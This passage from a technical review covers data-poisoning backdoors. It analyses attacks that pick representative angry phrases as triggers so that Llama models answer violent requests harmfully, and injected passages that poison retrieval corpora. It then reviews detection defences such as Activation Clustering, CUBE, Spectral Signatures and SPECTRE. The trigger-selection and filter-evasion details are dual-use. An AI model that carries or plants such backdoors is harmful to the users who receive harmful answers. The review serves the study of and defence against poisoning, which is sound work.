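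Dutta and colleagues also tested fearful phrases, and found that medoids beat the same number of random phrases by roughly 8 to 20 points in two Llama models. Medoids also did better with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a training method that first fits a reward model and then trains the language model to score well on it, though here they were compared only with the fixed token. For Llama-3.2-3B at 10% poisoning, the success rates on unseen phrases with PPO were 49.4% for the token and 75.4% for medoids, compared with 45.8% and 81.2% with direct preference optimization.

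In another test, the angry remark came later in the conversation, after the model had refused. The backdoor activated within three attempts in 75% of cases. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of only 37% per attempt would be enough to produce this result, so it is not directly comparable to the similar rates in the table.

An attacker may not have access to the target model's embeddings, so Dutta and colleagues tested an attack on Llama-3.2-1B with phrases chosen using OPT-1.3B's embeddings. At 10% poisoning, the success rate on unseen phrases was 69.5%, compared with 75.8% when the embeddings came from the target and 63.0% for random phrases. Both differences are within the sampling error. The advantage over random phrases was much clearer on new topics, where the success rates were 69.2% and 46.0%. So the selection seems to depend partly on properties of the phrases that different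 models represent similarly.

### Varying the number of components and clusters

Dutta and colleagues chose $r$ and $k$ through experiments on Llama-3.2-1B. Success on both seen and unseen phrases peaked at about ten principal components. Unintended harm fell slightly up to that point, then rose.

There was also an optimal number of clusters, which was much lower at the lower poisoning rate. They attribute this to the model needing to see a phrase several times to associate it with the harmful answer. With 425 altered examples, an attacker who uses 400 different phrases can show each one only about once. With 4,250 examples, the attacker can use many more phrases and still repeat each one several times.

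They reused these settings for the other five models without further tuning, so the results for those models aren't the best of many attempts. However, the random baseline always used the number of phrases that worked best for medoids, and random phrases might have done better with a different number.

### What "representative" means with 2,000 clusters

With 100 clusters, each medoid stands for 47 phrases on average, and it is reasonable to call it representative because it lies near the middle of a sizeable group. With 2,000 clusters, the average is only 2.35 phrases, and "representative" means much less. The medoid of a one-phrase cluster is just that phrase, and the choice of medoid in a two-phrase cluster is arbitrary because both phrases are equally far from the average. At least 650 of the 2,000 clusters must have one or two phrases, because there are only enough phrases for 1,350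 clusters to have three or more.

The remaining difference between medoid selection and a random draw is mainly coverage. Medoid selection takes exactly one phrase from every cluster, whereas a random draw of 2,000 from 4,700 misses both phrases in a given two-phrase cluster about 33% of the time. Medoid selection also takes every phrase that forms its own cluster, and these are often the least typical in the collection. At this setting, the method may benefit more from including unusual phrases than from finding typical ones.

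Coverage doesn't fully explain the results either. A random draw of 2,000 phrases contains 43% of the collection and shares about 850 phrases, on average, with the set of medoids, so most unseen phrases should have a close neighbour in both sets. Yet the gap between the two methods averages 17 points here, compared with 8 points for 100 phrases at 1% poisoning, where the two sets share only about two phrases. If the advantage came from choosing central phrases, we would expect a larger gap with 100 phrases than with 2,000. However, the poisoning rate also differs between the two settings.

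In the four larger models, going from 100 random phrases at 1% to 2,000 at 10% raised success by at most 2.5 points, while the medoids gained 12 to 17 points. At 10%, a single medoid did slightly better than 2,000 random phrases in these models. It is hard to see why so many varied examples would teach a model less about anger than one well-chosen phrase. Repeating the experiment with several independent random draws would show whether the pattern holds.

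The clearest evidence that central phrases make better triggers comes from attacks with only one trigger, where coverage is not a factor. A single medoid beat a single random phrase by 6 to 16.5 points in all six models at both poisoning rates. Dutta and colleagues averaged the random attack's score over models trained with different phrases, so one unlucky choice of phrase cannot explain why it was lower.

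When there are many triggers, one could separate the two explanations by taking a random member of each cluster, which would keep the coverage but remove the preference for the centre. The baselines don't include this. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* describes similar sampling for a different purpose. It clusters prompts by their embeddings and draws evenly from the clusters so that no one type of harm dominates the poisoned data.

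Some generalisation occurs even when the triggers are not chosen to be representative. *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on preference data, reports that poisoning can extend to triggers absent from the altered examples. The experiments with medoids therefore show that medoids strengthen an effect that already exists, and only the comparison with random phrases measures by how much.

### The influence-function argument

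Dutta and colleagues also use influence functions to give a theoretical reason why medoids should generalise. These functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more.

Let $\theta^*$ be the weights that minimise the loss on clean data. Add a poisoned example $z$ with a small weight $\epsilon$. The best weights then move by approximately

$$\theta_\epsilon-\theta^* \approx -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta^*,z)$$

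where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the loss on that example and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the clean loss curves in each direction. The training step is large where the loss is flat and small where it is steep.

Now take a test example $z'$, consisting of a violent request with an unseen angry phrase and the harmful answer marked as preferred. The change in its loss is approximately

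$$\ell(\theta_\epsilon,z')-\ell(\theta^*,z') \approx -\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*,z')^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta^*,z)$$

A fall in this loss means that the model has become more inclined to give the harmful answer. For direct preference optimization, each gradient is a multiple of $\phi$, the gradient of the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer. If one treats the multiples as constants, the average influence on unseen phrases is proportional to

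$$I \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(z')^\top H^{-1}\phi(z)\right]$$

The attack generalises well when this number is large, meaning that training on the chosen phrases moves the weights in a direction that also helps with unseen phrases.

To connect this with clustering, Dutta and colleagues assume that phrases with similar embeddings have similar gradients, at least within a cluster:

$$\lVert\phi(z_1)-\phi(z_2)\rVert \le L\,\lVert f(z_1)-f(z_2)\rVert$$

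Here $f$ gives the embedding and $L$ is a constant. A medoid is close to the other members of its cluster, so its gradient should resemble theirs. They also assume that each phrase has a negligible effect on clusters other than its own, and add up the effects within each cluster.

The derivation up to the formula for $I$ is standard, but it describes a much smaller intervention than the attack. The derivation requires a very small $\epsilon$, weights at an exact minimum and a Hessian with only positive eigenvalues. The attack altered up to 10% of the data and trained for one pass, which may not reach a minimum. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the real $\epsilon$ is much larger, and use this to explain why repeating a trigger helps.

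The assumption that other clusters have little influence on an unseen phrase is more plausible with 100 clusters than with 2,000. When a cluster has only two or three members, the phrases in neighbouring clusters may be nearly as similar as those inside it. They could then have considerable influence on an unseen phrase, and adding up only the effects within clusters would leave out much of the total.

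The argument for PCA is weaker still. Dutta and colleagues reason that projection brings the phrases closer together, which makes their gradients more alike. But projection onto any set of perpendicular unit directions $U$ satisfies

$$\lVert U^\top(a-b)\rVert \le \lVert a-b\rVert$$

for every pair of embeddings $a$ and $b$. Distances would also shrink with ten random directions, or with the ten least relevant to anger. The smoothness assumption concerns distances between the original embeddings, and those don't change. For example, the points $(0,0)$ and $(0.1,5)$ are 0.1 apart after projection onto the first axis but still about 5 apart in the original space. The assumption therefore allows their gradients to differ by $5L$. PCA may still help by removing irrelevant variation before k-means runs, but that is an empirical claim, and the experiments with different values of $r$ support it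 better than the theory does.

Even truly similar gradients do not guarantee a large influence, because $H^{-1}$ gives extra weight to flat directions. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. The gradients $(1,0.1)$ and $(1,-0.1)$ are almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Their influence on each other is

$$\frac{1\times 1}{1}+\frac{0.1\times(-0.1)}{0.01}=1-1=0$$

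so training on one would do nothing for the other. Dutta and colleagues suggest that PCA steers the poisoned gradients towards flat directions, since clean preference data contain few highly emotional examples. The principal components, however, are directions in embedding space, while the Hessian describes directions in the space of the model's weights. The smoothness assumption limits how fast gradients can change, but it does not determine which weight directions correspond to the retained components. One could test the whole argument by computing gradients for medoids, random phrases and unseen phrases and checking which of the first two align better with the third.

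### Clustering queries in attacks on search systems

Attackers have also used k-means against search systems that compare embeddings. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied dense retrievers, which convert queries and passages into vectors and return the passages whose vectors have the largest inner product with the query's. They clustered training queries by their embeddings and, for each cluster, generated one passage designed to rank highly for its queries. This is not a backdoor, because they added the passages to the searchable collection and left the retriever unchanged.

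In this setting, the cluster average has a direct mathematical role. For $m$ queries $q_i$ and a passage $a$, with encoders $E_q$ and $E_p$,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}E_q(q_i)^\top E_p(a)=\bar q^\top E_p(a)$$

where $\bar q$ is the average query embedding. A passage that matches the average therefore has a high average similarity to the whole cluster, with no assumption about gradients or training. It may still rank poorly for individual queries, especially in a broad cluster.

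The number of passages the attack needed varied widely between retrievers. For the retriever Contriever, a single passage appeared in the top 20 results for 84.2% of unseen queries from Natural Questions, a collection of search questions. For DPR, which was trained on that collection, a single passage never appeared in the top 20, and 50 passages succeeded on only 18.8% of queries. With 500 passages, the attack succeeded on at least half of the queries for every single-vector retriever tested. Fifty passages made for Contriever using Natural Questions also worked on 94.1% of questions in a financial collection.

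Both attacks start from a sample of the inputs they target. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) notes that Zhong and colleagues assume access to a complete set of training queries. Dutta and colleagues had to decide in advance what angry phrases look like. But the search attack depended much more on which encoder was used. Passages made for one retriever succeeded on fewer than 0.5% of queries with a similar retriever and never with one from another family, whereas the angry phrases still worked when selected using a different model's embeddings.

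The generated passages also read unnaturally, so simple filters could detect them. Medoid triggers are ordinary sentences, and adding them raised perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, by 2.7%, compared with 59% for the fixed token. Dutta and colleagues tried six defences, and none reduced the attack's success rate on unseen phrases below 50%.

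## Finding poisoned examples by splitting each class in two

Defenders can use the same kind of clustering to look for poisoned data. Activation Clustering, which Chen and colleagues published in 2018, is meant for a defender who has a labelled training set from an untrusted source and no verified clean data for comparison. The attacker may have altered some examples and their labels, but does not control how the defender trains the model.

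The method relies on the embeddings of the attacked class forming two groups, one poisoned and one clean, while those of every other class form only one. In the original experiments, splitting each class with k-means separated the two groups almost perfectly. It was harder to decide which splits were due to poisoning.

### The procedure

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer as one vector.
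3. Group the vectors by class.
4. Reduce the vectors in each group to about ten dimensions.
5. Run k-means with $k=2$ on each group.
6. Decide for each class whether one of the two clusters is poisoned.
7. Remove the poisoned examples or correct their labels, and retrain.

Chen and colleagues describe step 3 in two ways. They group the examples by training label in the text, but by the trained network's predicted class in the pseudocode. Both methods put an example in the same group if the network predicts its training label, even a false one. Otherwise, grouping by label seems safer because it keeps each poisoned example in the class where the attacker put it.

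Chen and colleagues used ICA in step 4, but they don't report how much better it worked than PCA. BackdoorBench, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, uses PCA instead. Chen and colleagues released their code in the open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and the current documentation of its *art.defences.detector.poison* module lists PCA, ICA and t-SNE as options. Using t-SNE is risky because k-means divides the examples by the distances between them, which t-SNE doesn't preserve. Two published results for "Activation Clustering" may therefore come from noticeably different procedures.

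### Three rules for judging a cluster

K-means splits a class in two whether it is clean or poisoned, so step 6 needs a rule for telling them apart. Chen and colleagues propose three. We can compare them on a class of 1,000 images labelled as speed limit signs, 100 of which are really stop signs with a sticker, assuming that k-means separates the two kinds perfectly.

The cheapest rule compares the sizes of the clusters. If they contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ examples, the inspector flags the smaller one when

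$$\frac{\min(n_1,n_2)}{n_1+n_2} < p$$

where $p$ is the largest share of the class that the inspector thinks an attacker could have poisoned. The rule works if clean classes split into roughly equal halves and poisoned classes do not. In the example the share is 100/1,000, or 10%. A limit of 15% flags the 100 stop signs. A limit of 10% doesn't, even though the inspector guessed the attacker's share exactly. In a workshop version of the paper, Chen and colleagues write "≤" instead of "<", which would flag this cluster. But a single clean image in the wrong cluster would raise the share to 10.1%, and the rule would miss all 100.

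The limit therefore needs some margin, but a high limit can flag clean images. If a clean class of 1,000 images splits into groups of 700 and 300, a limit of 35% flags the 300. The rule also fails if the attacker poisons more of the class than the limit allows, as Guo and colleagues point out.

The second rule uses the average silhouette score of the class:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i$$

If $S$ is above a threshold, two clusters fit the class well, and the inspector treats the smaller one as poisoned. This assumes that the attacker has poisoned less than half of the class. Chen and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from clean data of the same kind, or choosing a value between 0.10 and 0.15. The rule needs no further training, only the distance between every pair of examples, and a class of 1,000 has 499,500 pairs.

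Exclusionary reclassification, the third rule, requires the inspector to train a new network without the suspect cluster and then use it to classify that cluster. Let $l$ be the number of examples that the new network assigns to their training label, and $m$ the number that it assigns to the most common other class. The score is

$$\text{ExRe}=\frac{l}{m}$$

and the inspector flags the cluster if the score is below a threshold, by default 1. In the example, the new network has never seen a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. Suppose it classifies 92 of the 100 excluded images as stop signs and 3 as speed limits. The score is 3/92, or about 0.03, so the inspector flags the cluster and also learns which class the images came from. If the 100 images had been ordinary speed-limit signs, most of them should have kept their label, giving a score well above 1.

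If the inspector removes the 900 real speed-limit signs, the only "speed limits" left in training are the stop signs with stickers. The new network would then probably misclassify the real signs, and the rule would flag the clean cluster. Testing the smaller cluster avoids this as long as the poisoned examples are a minority. The rule also depends on the poisoned images having false labels. In a clean-label attack their labels are correct, so a new network is likely to predict the same labels, and the rule is likely to miss the attack.

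With ten classes, testing each class's smaller cluster separately takes ten extra training runs. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox saves time by rechecking only the clusters that a faster rule has marked as suspicious. The recheck can correct false alarms, but it cannot find a poisoned cluster that the faster rule missed.

### Detection results on digits, road signs and film reviews

Chen and colleagues first measured how well k-means separated poisoned from clean examples, leaving aside the choice of rule. On the MNIST digits, the trigger was a pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom right corner. They added it to images of each digit and labelled the copies as the next digit, with 9 becoming 0, so all ten classes contained poisoned images. The network had only two convolutional and two fully connected layers.

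With 10% of each class poisoned, they report that clustering the activations put 99.97% of images in the correct cluster, with an F1 score of 99.96%. Results at 15% and 33% were nearly identical. At 10% poisoning, clustering the raw pixels instead gave an F1 score of 15.8% and an accuracy of 58.6%, while flagging no images would have been 90% accurate. At 33% poisoning, the F1 score for raw pixels rose to 86.4%, still well below the score for activations.

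The figures reported for 10% poisoning may come from a different run. The F1 score is

$$F_1=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

If 10% of the images were poisoned and 0.03% of all images were put in the wrong cluster, the F1 score should be about 99.85%. For the digit 0, where rounding affects the estimate least, the published accuracy of 99.89% and F1 score of 99.83% imply that about a third of the class was poisoned. Detection was close to perfect whichever share was poisoned, but the exact figures for 10% are uncertain.

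The road-sign experiment used images of signs cropped from video taken in a moving car and sorted into five classes. The poisoned images were stop signs with a picture of a yellow note added, labelled as speed limits. Detection was perfect at both poisoning rates tested, 15% and 33%. The paper describes both rates as shares of the stop-sign class, but elsewhere it describes the 15% as a share of the speed-limit class. The network did not learn the backdoor when poisoned images made up 10% or less of the target class, so the experiment does not show how well the method finds poisoned signs when they are rarer.

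The text experiment used film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. Chen and colleagues copied positive reviews, added the signature "travelerthehorse" at the end and labelled the copies negative. K-means again separated the two groups perfectly, into 4,798 clean and 479 poisoned reviews. They give the poisoning rate as 10%, which matches the ratio of poisoned to clean reviews. The size rule instead uses the poisoned share of all reviews labelled negative, which is 9.1%.

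A class that already contains distinct subgroups could defeat the method, because k-means might separate those subgroups and leave the poisoned examples among them. To test this, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. Detection accuracy was 99.9% and the F1 score was 99.7%. They also poisoned the warning signs, which range from pedestrian crossings to road dips, with both stop signs and speed limits, and detection was perfect. These experiments varied the source of the poisoned images, but Chen and colleagues describe only one trigger for each dataset, so the results provide little evidence about how the method handles several different triggers in one class.

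Chen and colleagues suggest that the method withstood these tests because the network didn't need to distinguish a 7 from an 8 once both had the same label, but still had to distinguish a clean 4 from the merged class. A 4 with the trigger still looks much like other 4s, and when they plotted the activations, the poisoned images did lie close to clean images of their source digits. If they are right, much of the separation comes from the false labels, and the trigger may contribute less than the near-perfect results suggest.

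### How reliably the rules flagged poisoned classes

Chen and colleagues then applied all three rules to ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version:

| Class | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Smaller cluster, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean | ExRe, poisoned | ExRe, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% | 47% | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 15.18 |
| Digit 1 | 15% | 42% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 | 8.92 |
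| Digit 2 | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 8.35 |
| Digit 3 | 15% | 44% | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 6.49 |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0 | 15.47 |
| Digit 5 | 15% | 37% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0 | 9.40 |
| Digits 7 to 9 merged | 15% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 23.74 |
| Speed-limit signs | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 5.83 |
| Negative reviews | 9% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 315.5 |

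*Results from Chen and colleagues (2018). The smaller cluster is given as a share of its class.*

Exclusionary reclassification was correct in all twenty cases with the default threshold of 1, and Chen and colleagues recommend it over the other two methods. Some of the published scores do not match the percentages beside them, but those percentages lead to the same twenty decisions. The margin was fairly narrow for the clean version of digit 5, where the new network assigned only 57% of the excluded images to their own label. K-means may have separated out one way of writing a 5, leaving the new network few examples of it to learn from. A class with a rare and unusual subgroup could produce a false alarm in this way.

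The size rule has less room for error. The largest poisoned cluster contains 29% of its class and the smallest clean one 30%, so only a limit between those values would sort all twenty cases correctly. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, a 2026 paper on medical images, uses a default limit of 35%, which would have flagged all ten poisoned classes here and two clean ones. The paper acknowledges that the limit does not eliminate false positives and includes unpoisoned datasets in its tests for this reason.

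Even a limit that is too high is better than none. One option in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has no limit and always treats the smaller cluster as poisoned. On the ten clean classes in the table, it would flag an average of 40% of the examples.

The silhouette rule was the weakest. A threshold of 0.10 catches eight of the ten poisoned classes but also flags three clean ones. At 0.12 it still catches eight and flags no clean classes, though an inspector could not have known to choose that value. At 0.15 it catches six or seven, depending on rounding. For the warning signs, the poisoned and clean versions have the same score to two decimal places, so even a clean copy of the data would not have helped much. The poisoned version scored low even though k-means had separated every poisoned sign correctly, because the clusters were broad compared with the distance between them.

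After finding the poisoned images, Chen and colleagues also repaired the digit model. They restored the images' original labels and continued training on those images alone. This took 14 passes over the relabeled images, while training from scratch took 80 passes over the full dataset. In a model trained on data that were 33% poisoned, the error on a mixture of clean and triggered test images fell from 31–35%, depending on the digit, to at most 1.6%.

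These results are from 2018 and used small networks, conspicuous triggers, and at least 9% poisoning of the target class. According to Guo and colleagues, later experiments confirmed that k-means can separate poisoned images perfectly on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the trigger is visible, but often could not when the trigger was subtler, such as a single altered pixel on CIFAR-10.

### CUBE and later tests on text

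The film reviews were only a first test on text, with an odd signature that occurred nowhere else. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, tested a wider range of triggers on BERT, a much larger pretrained language model, and proposed a related defence called CUBE. It also starts by training a model on the suspect data and taking its embeddings, but differs from Activation Clustering in the steps that follow:

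- It reduces the embeddings to ten dimensions with UMAP instead of ICA.
- It clusters them with HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that needs neither a fixed radius nor a set number of clusters.
- For each label it keeps only the largest cluster and discards everything else.

CUBE therefore treats the largest cluster with each label as clean, without testing whether the class is poisoned. The inspector doesn't have to choose a threshold, but the method can discard clean images. Suppose the 900 clean images in the earlier example form two clusters of 500 and 400. CUBE would keep the 500 and discard the other 400 along with the 100 poisoned ones. If the clean images split into many clusters of fewer than 100, it would keep the poisoned images instead. UMAP adds some risk of these errors because it can make groups look more distinct than they are.

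In practice the loss of good data was small. On an unpoisoned set of film reviews called SST-2, a model trained after CUBE's filtering had an accuracy of 90.7%, compared with 91.1% without it. Cui and colleagues then poisoned 10% of the whole training set with four kinds of trigger. If the two classes were equal in size to begin with, this is about 18% of the target class. They filtered the data, retrained the model and measured the attack success rate:

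| Trigger | No defence | ONION | CUBE | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100.0 | 29.9 | 15.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed sentence | 100.0 | 49.8 | 24.0 | 15.4 |
| Sentence structure | 86.1 | 89.3 | 45.6 | 32.5 |
| Writing style | 77.3 | 83.4 | 22.4 | 29.0 |

*Attack success rate on SST-2, in percent, from Cui and colleagues. The perfect filter removes every poisoned review and no clean ones.*

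The last column, which shows a perfect filter's results, is the right baseline for CUBE, rather than zero. Against that baseline, CUBE did well on the rare word and the fixed sentence. It did less well on sentence structure, where a gap of 13 points suggests that some poisoned reviews remained. CUBE's result for writing style is better than the perfect filter's, probably because of ordinary variation between training runs.

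The last two rows are the most relevant to distributional triggers. ONION, which looks for out-of-place words, had no useful effect in those rows, while CUBE removed much of the backdoor. Cui and colleagues chose the reviews to poison at random, so roughly half of them should already have had the target label. The separation in this experiment was therefore probably due at least partly to the trigger itself, not only to false labels.

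On a dataset of toxic posts, however, CUBE cut the success rates of the sentence, structure and style triggers to between 5% and 10.5% but left the rare-word attack at 100%. Accuracy on clean posts stayed at 95%, so CUBE probably kept most of the clean posts, along with the poisoned ones. Evidently, clustering can miss an easily spotted trigger in one dataset that it catches in another. These experiments measure only the retrained model, so they do not show what share of the poisoned examples CUBE found.

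The results are weaker for models that write free text. Question-answering data has no small set of labels, so the inspector cannot divide it into classes and compare examples within each one. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) tested CUBE on the chat model Vicuna-7B. CUBE mislabelled many clean examples as poisoned, and its clusters had negative silhouette scores on the question-answering dataset WebQA. The paper proposes a competing method that clusters gradients, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

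CUBE is still used, however. *GradSentry* (2026) includes it as a baseline for filtering the fine-tuning data of Llama-2-7B, and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses it to find the examples from which a second step estimates the trigger. The second paper evaluates only the complete procedure and doesn't report CUBE's precision or recall, so a good final result could mean either that CUBE found most of the poisoned examples or that the repair works even from an incomplete set.

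*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) applies Activation Clustering to generative models that write program code, again using the last hidden layer and two clusters. According to the paper, the method often depends on explicit triggers, which produce distinctive activations. An attacker may be able to poison a code generator without one, by pairing ordinary requests with insecure code.

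## Finding poisoned examples along the directions of greatest variance

Activation Clustering splits every class in two and then needs a way to tell whether the split indicates poisoning. Spectral Signatures, also from 2018 (Tran et al.), finds the direction in which the embeddings of a class vary most and removes the examples farthest out along it, without forming clusters. This works if the poisoned examples cause most of that variation, which depends on both their number and their distance from the clean ones.

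### The procedure

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset and compute an embedding $e_i$ for each training example.
2. Take all the examples with one label and subtract their average $\bar e$.
3. Find the direction $v$ of greatest variance. This is the first principal direction of the class, or equivalently the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred embeddings.
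4. Score each example by the square of its projection onto $v$.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, taking 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have added.
6. Do the same for every other label, then retrain from scratch.

The score in step 4 is

$$\tau_i = \big((e_i-\bar e)^\top v\big)^2$$

Step 5 needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, which the inspector has to guess. It also removes clean data from every class. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 250, the filter discards 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all, of which at most 250 are poisoned. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, point out that the original evaluation assumed knowledge of the target class, so its results probably leave out most of this loss of clean data.

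### The separation condition

Suppose a share $p$ of a class is poisoned. Tran and colleagues call the two groups spectrally separable if some threshold $t$ satisfies

$$\Pr_{\text{clean}}\big[\,|(e-\bar e)^\top v|>t\,\big]<p \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{\text{poisoned}}\big[\,|(e-\bar e)^\top v|<t\,\big]<p$$

That is, few clean examples lie beyond the threshold and few poisoned ones lie within it. They prove that this holds if neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction and the group averages are far enough apart:

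$$\lVert\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poisoned}}\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{p}$$

The required distance between the averages grows as poisoning becomes rarer, and roughly doubles when there are a quarter as many poisoned examples. Even when the condition holds, as much as a share $p$ of the clean examples may lie beyond the threshold, nearly as many as there are poisoned examples.

The condition is sufficient, but the method can work well without it. In one experiment, Tran and colleagues added planes to the "bird" class, which moved the average embedding by 6.2. If they added 500 planes to 5,000 birds, the planes' average embedding was about 68 from the birds'. The largest variance among the clean birds was at least 285, so the guarantee would require a distance of at least 137. Yet in every attack they report at this poisoning rate on the same type of network, their filter removed nearly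 all the poisoned images.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested 18 combinations of trigger and class pair, using a single coloured pixel, a small X or a small L as the trigger. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a target class of 5,000. When they added 500, at most seven remained after filtering. When they added 250, none remained in half of the attacks, but 57 remained in the worst one.

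Even those 57 were too few to keep the backdoor working. The retrained network assigned the target label to 2.0% of new images with the trigger, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on clean data. Before filtering, this attack had succeeded on 74.2% of such images, the lowest rate of the 18 attacks. The filter generally missed more images when the backdoor was weaker, perhaps because a network that has only partly learned a trigger amplifies it less.

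Clean images in a varied class have higher variance, which could hide the poisoned ones. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and poisoned it with cars. The filter removed every poisoned car in all eight runs. Simpler scores were less reliable. Embedding lengths overlapped substantially between clean and poisoned images, and projecting the embeddings onto a random direction did not separate them either.

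### Why the method misses rare triggers

A short calculation shows when the trigger's direction has the greatest variance. Suppose the trigger shifts the poisoned embeddings by a distance $D$ along one direction, and both groups have variance $s$ along it. If the clean average is at 0 and the poisoned average at $D$, the class average is at $pD$. The clean group is then $pD$ away from the class average and the poisoned group is $(1-p)D$ away. The total variance is the variance within the groups plus the average squared distance of the groups from the class average:

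$$s+(1-p)(pD)^2+p\big((1-p)D\big)^2 = s+p(1-p)D^2$$

Suppose $s=1$, $D=10$, and the clean examples' largest variance is 9, along an axis other than the trigger's direction. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the variance along the trigger's direction is $1+0.09\times100=10$. This is larger than 9, so Spectral Signatures uses the trigger's direction. The poisoned group's average is 9 from the class average and the clean group's is only 1 from it, so the scores separate the two groups almost perfectly.

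If 1% of the class is poisoned, the variance along the trigger's direction is only 1.99, so the method scores examples along the other axis, which the trigger doesn't affect. In a class of 5,000 with 50 poisoned examples, it would remove 75 examples, and on average fewer than one of them would be poisoned. A histogram along the trigger's direction would still show two distinct groups, because the trigger shifts each poisoned embedding by ten standard deviations. In this example, the trigger's direction has the greatest variance only when at least about 8.8% of the class is poisoned.

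The share $p$ here refers to one class. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, which proposes a detector combining the two methods, gives the conversion from a rate for the whole set. If the target class originally makes up a share $q$ of the dataset and the attacker adds a share $\rho$ of poisoned examples, then

$$p=\frac{\rho}{q+\rho}$$

With ten equal classes, poisoned examples that make up 1% of the whole set make up 9.1% of the target class, which is just enough in the example for the trigger's direction to have the greatest variance. Free text has no classes to concentrate the poisoned examples. At the lowest poisoning rate that Souly and colleagues tested successfully, 0.00016% of the training text, the trigger in the example would have to shift embeddings by more than 2,200 standard deviations for its direction to have the greatest variance.

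A high poisoning rate doesn't help if $D$ is small. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter against correctly labelled poisoned images that did not show the trigger. The filter flagged 135 images in a class with 100 poisoned ones, but for most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images were poisoned. The paper attributes this to the small separation between the poisoned images and the target class.

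### Whitening with a robust covariance

Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so it should stop large but harmless variation from hiding the trigger. But ordinary whitening uses the covariance of all the examples, including the poisoned ones. In the example with 1% poisoning, it would divide the variance of 1.99 by 1.99 and the variance of 9 by 9. Both directions would then have a variance of 1, so neither would stand out as the direction of greatest variance.

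Whitening with the covariance of the clean examples alone would leave the variance along the trigger's direction at 1.99 and reduce the other to 1, so the trigger's direction would have the greatest variance. The inspector doesn't know which examples are clean, so *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) estimates the clean covariance with a method designed to tolerate some corrupted data. The method compares the points with those expected from a normal distribution with the same covariance. If too many are extreme, it drops some of them and estimates the covariance again, stopping when the rest look normally distributed.

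This estimate needs far more examples than there are dimensions. The embeddings had 4,096 dimensions and each class had only 5,000 clean images, so SPECTRE first projects each class onto its top $k$ principal directions. After whitening, it scores each example along all $k$ directions. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the whitened data along direction $j$ and $z_{ij}$ is the projection of example $i$ onto it, the score is

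$$\tau_i=\frac{\sum_j w_j z_{ij}^2}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j=\exp\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{\lambda_j-1}{\lambda_{\max}-1}\right)$$

After whitening, clean data should have a variance of about 1 in every direction, so directions without a trigger get a weight of about 1. Hayase and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 4, which gives the direction of greatest variance a weight of about 55. With a very large $\alpha$, the score would depend only on that direction, as in Spectral Signatures. With $\alpha=0$, it would be the squared length of the embedding divided by $k$.

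The weighted score, the intermediate setting, was safer than either extreme. With 500 added images that shared the same coloured pixel, scoring by length left 3 poisoned images in the data, scoring by the top direction left 118, and the weighted score left none. With 62 poisoned images and three different pixels, scoring by length left 22, and the other two methods left 5 each.

They reran Spectral Signatures alongside SPECTRE on CIFAR-10, with trucks labelled as deer. Both filters received the true number of poisoned images:

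| Trigger | Poisoned images | Success, no filter | Removed by Spectral Signatures | Success afterwards | Removed by SPECTRE | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| Two pixels | 500 | 98.7% | 172 | 91.4% | 495 | 0.0% |
| Two pixels | 250 | 88.8% | 9 | 81.7% | 237 | 0.2% |
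| Wave pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 97.6% | 493 | 0.4% |
| Wave pattern | 250 | 96.1% | 2 | 96.8% | 249 | 0.1% |

*Results from Hayase and colleagues. Success is the attack success rate on new images with the trigger. Each poisoned training image in the two-pixel attack contained one of the pixels, and each test image contained both.*

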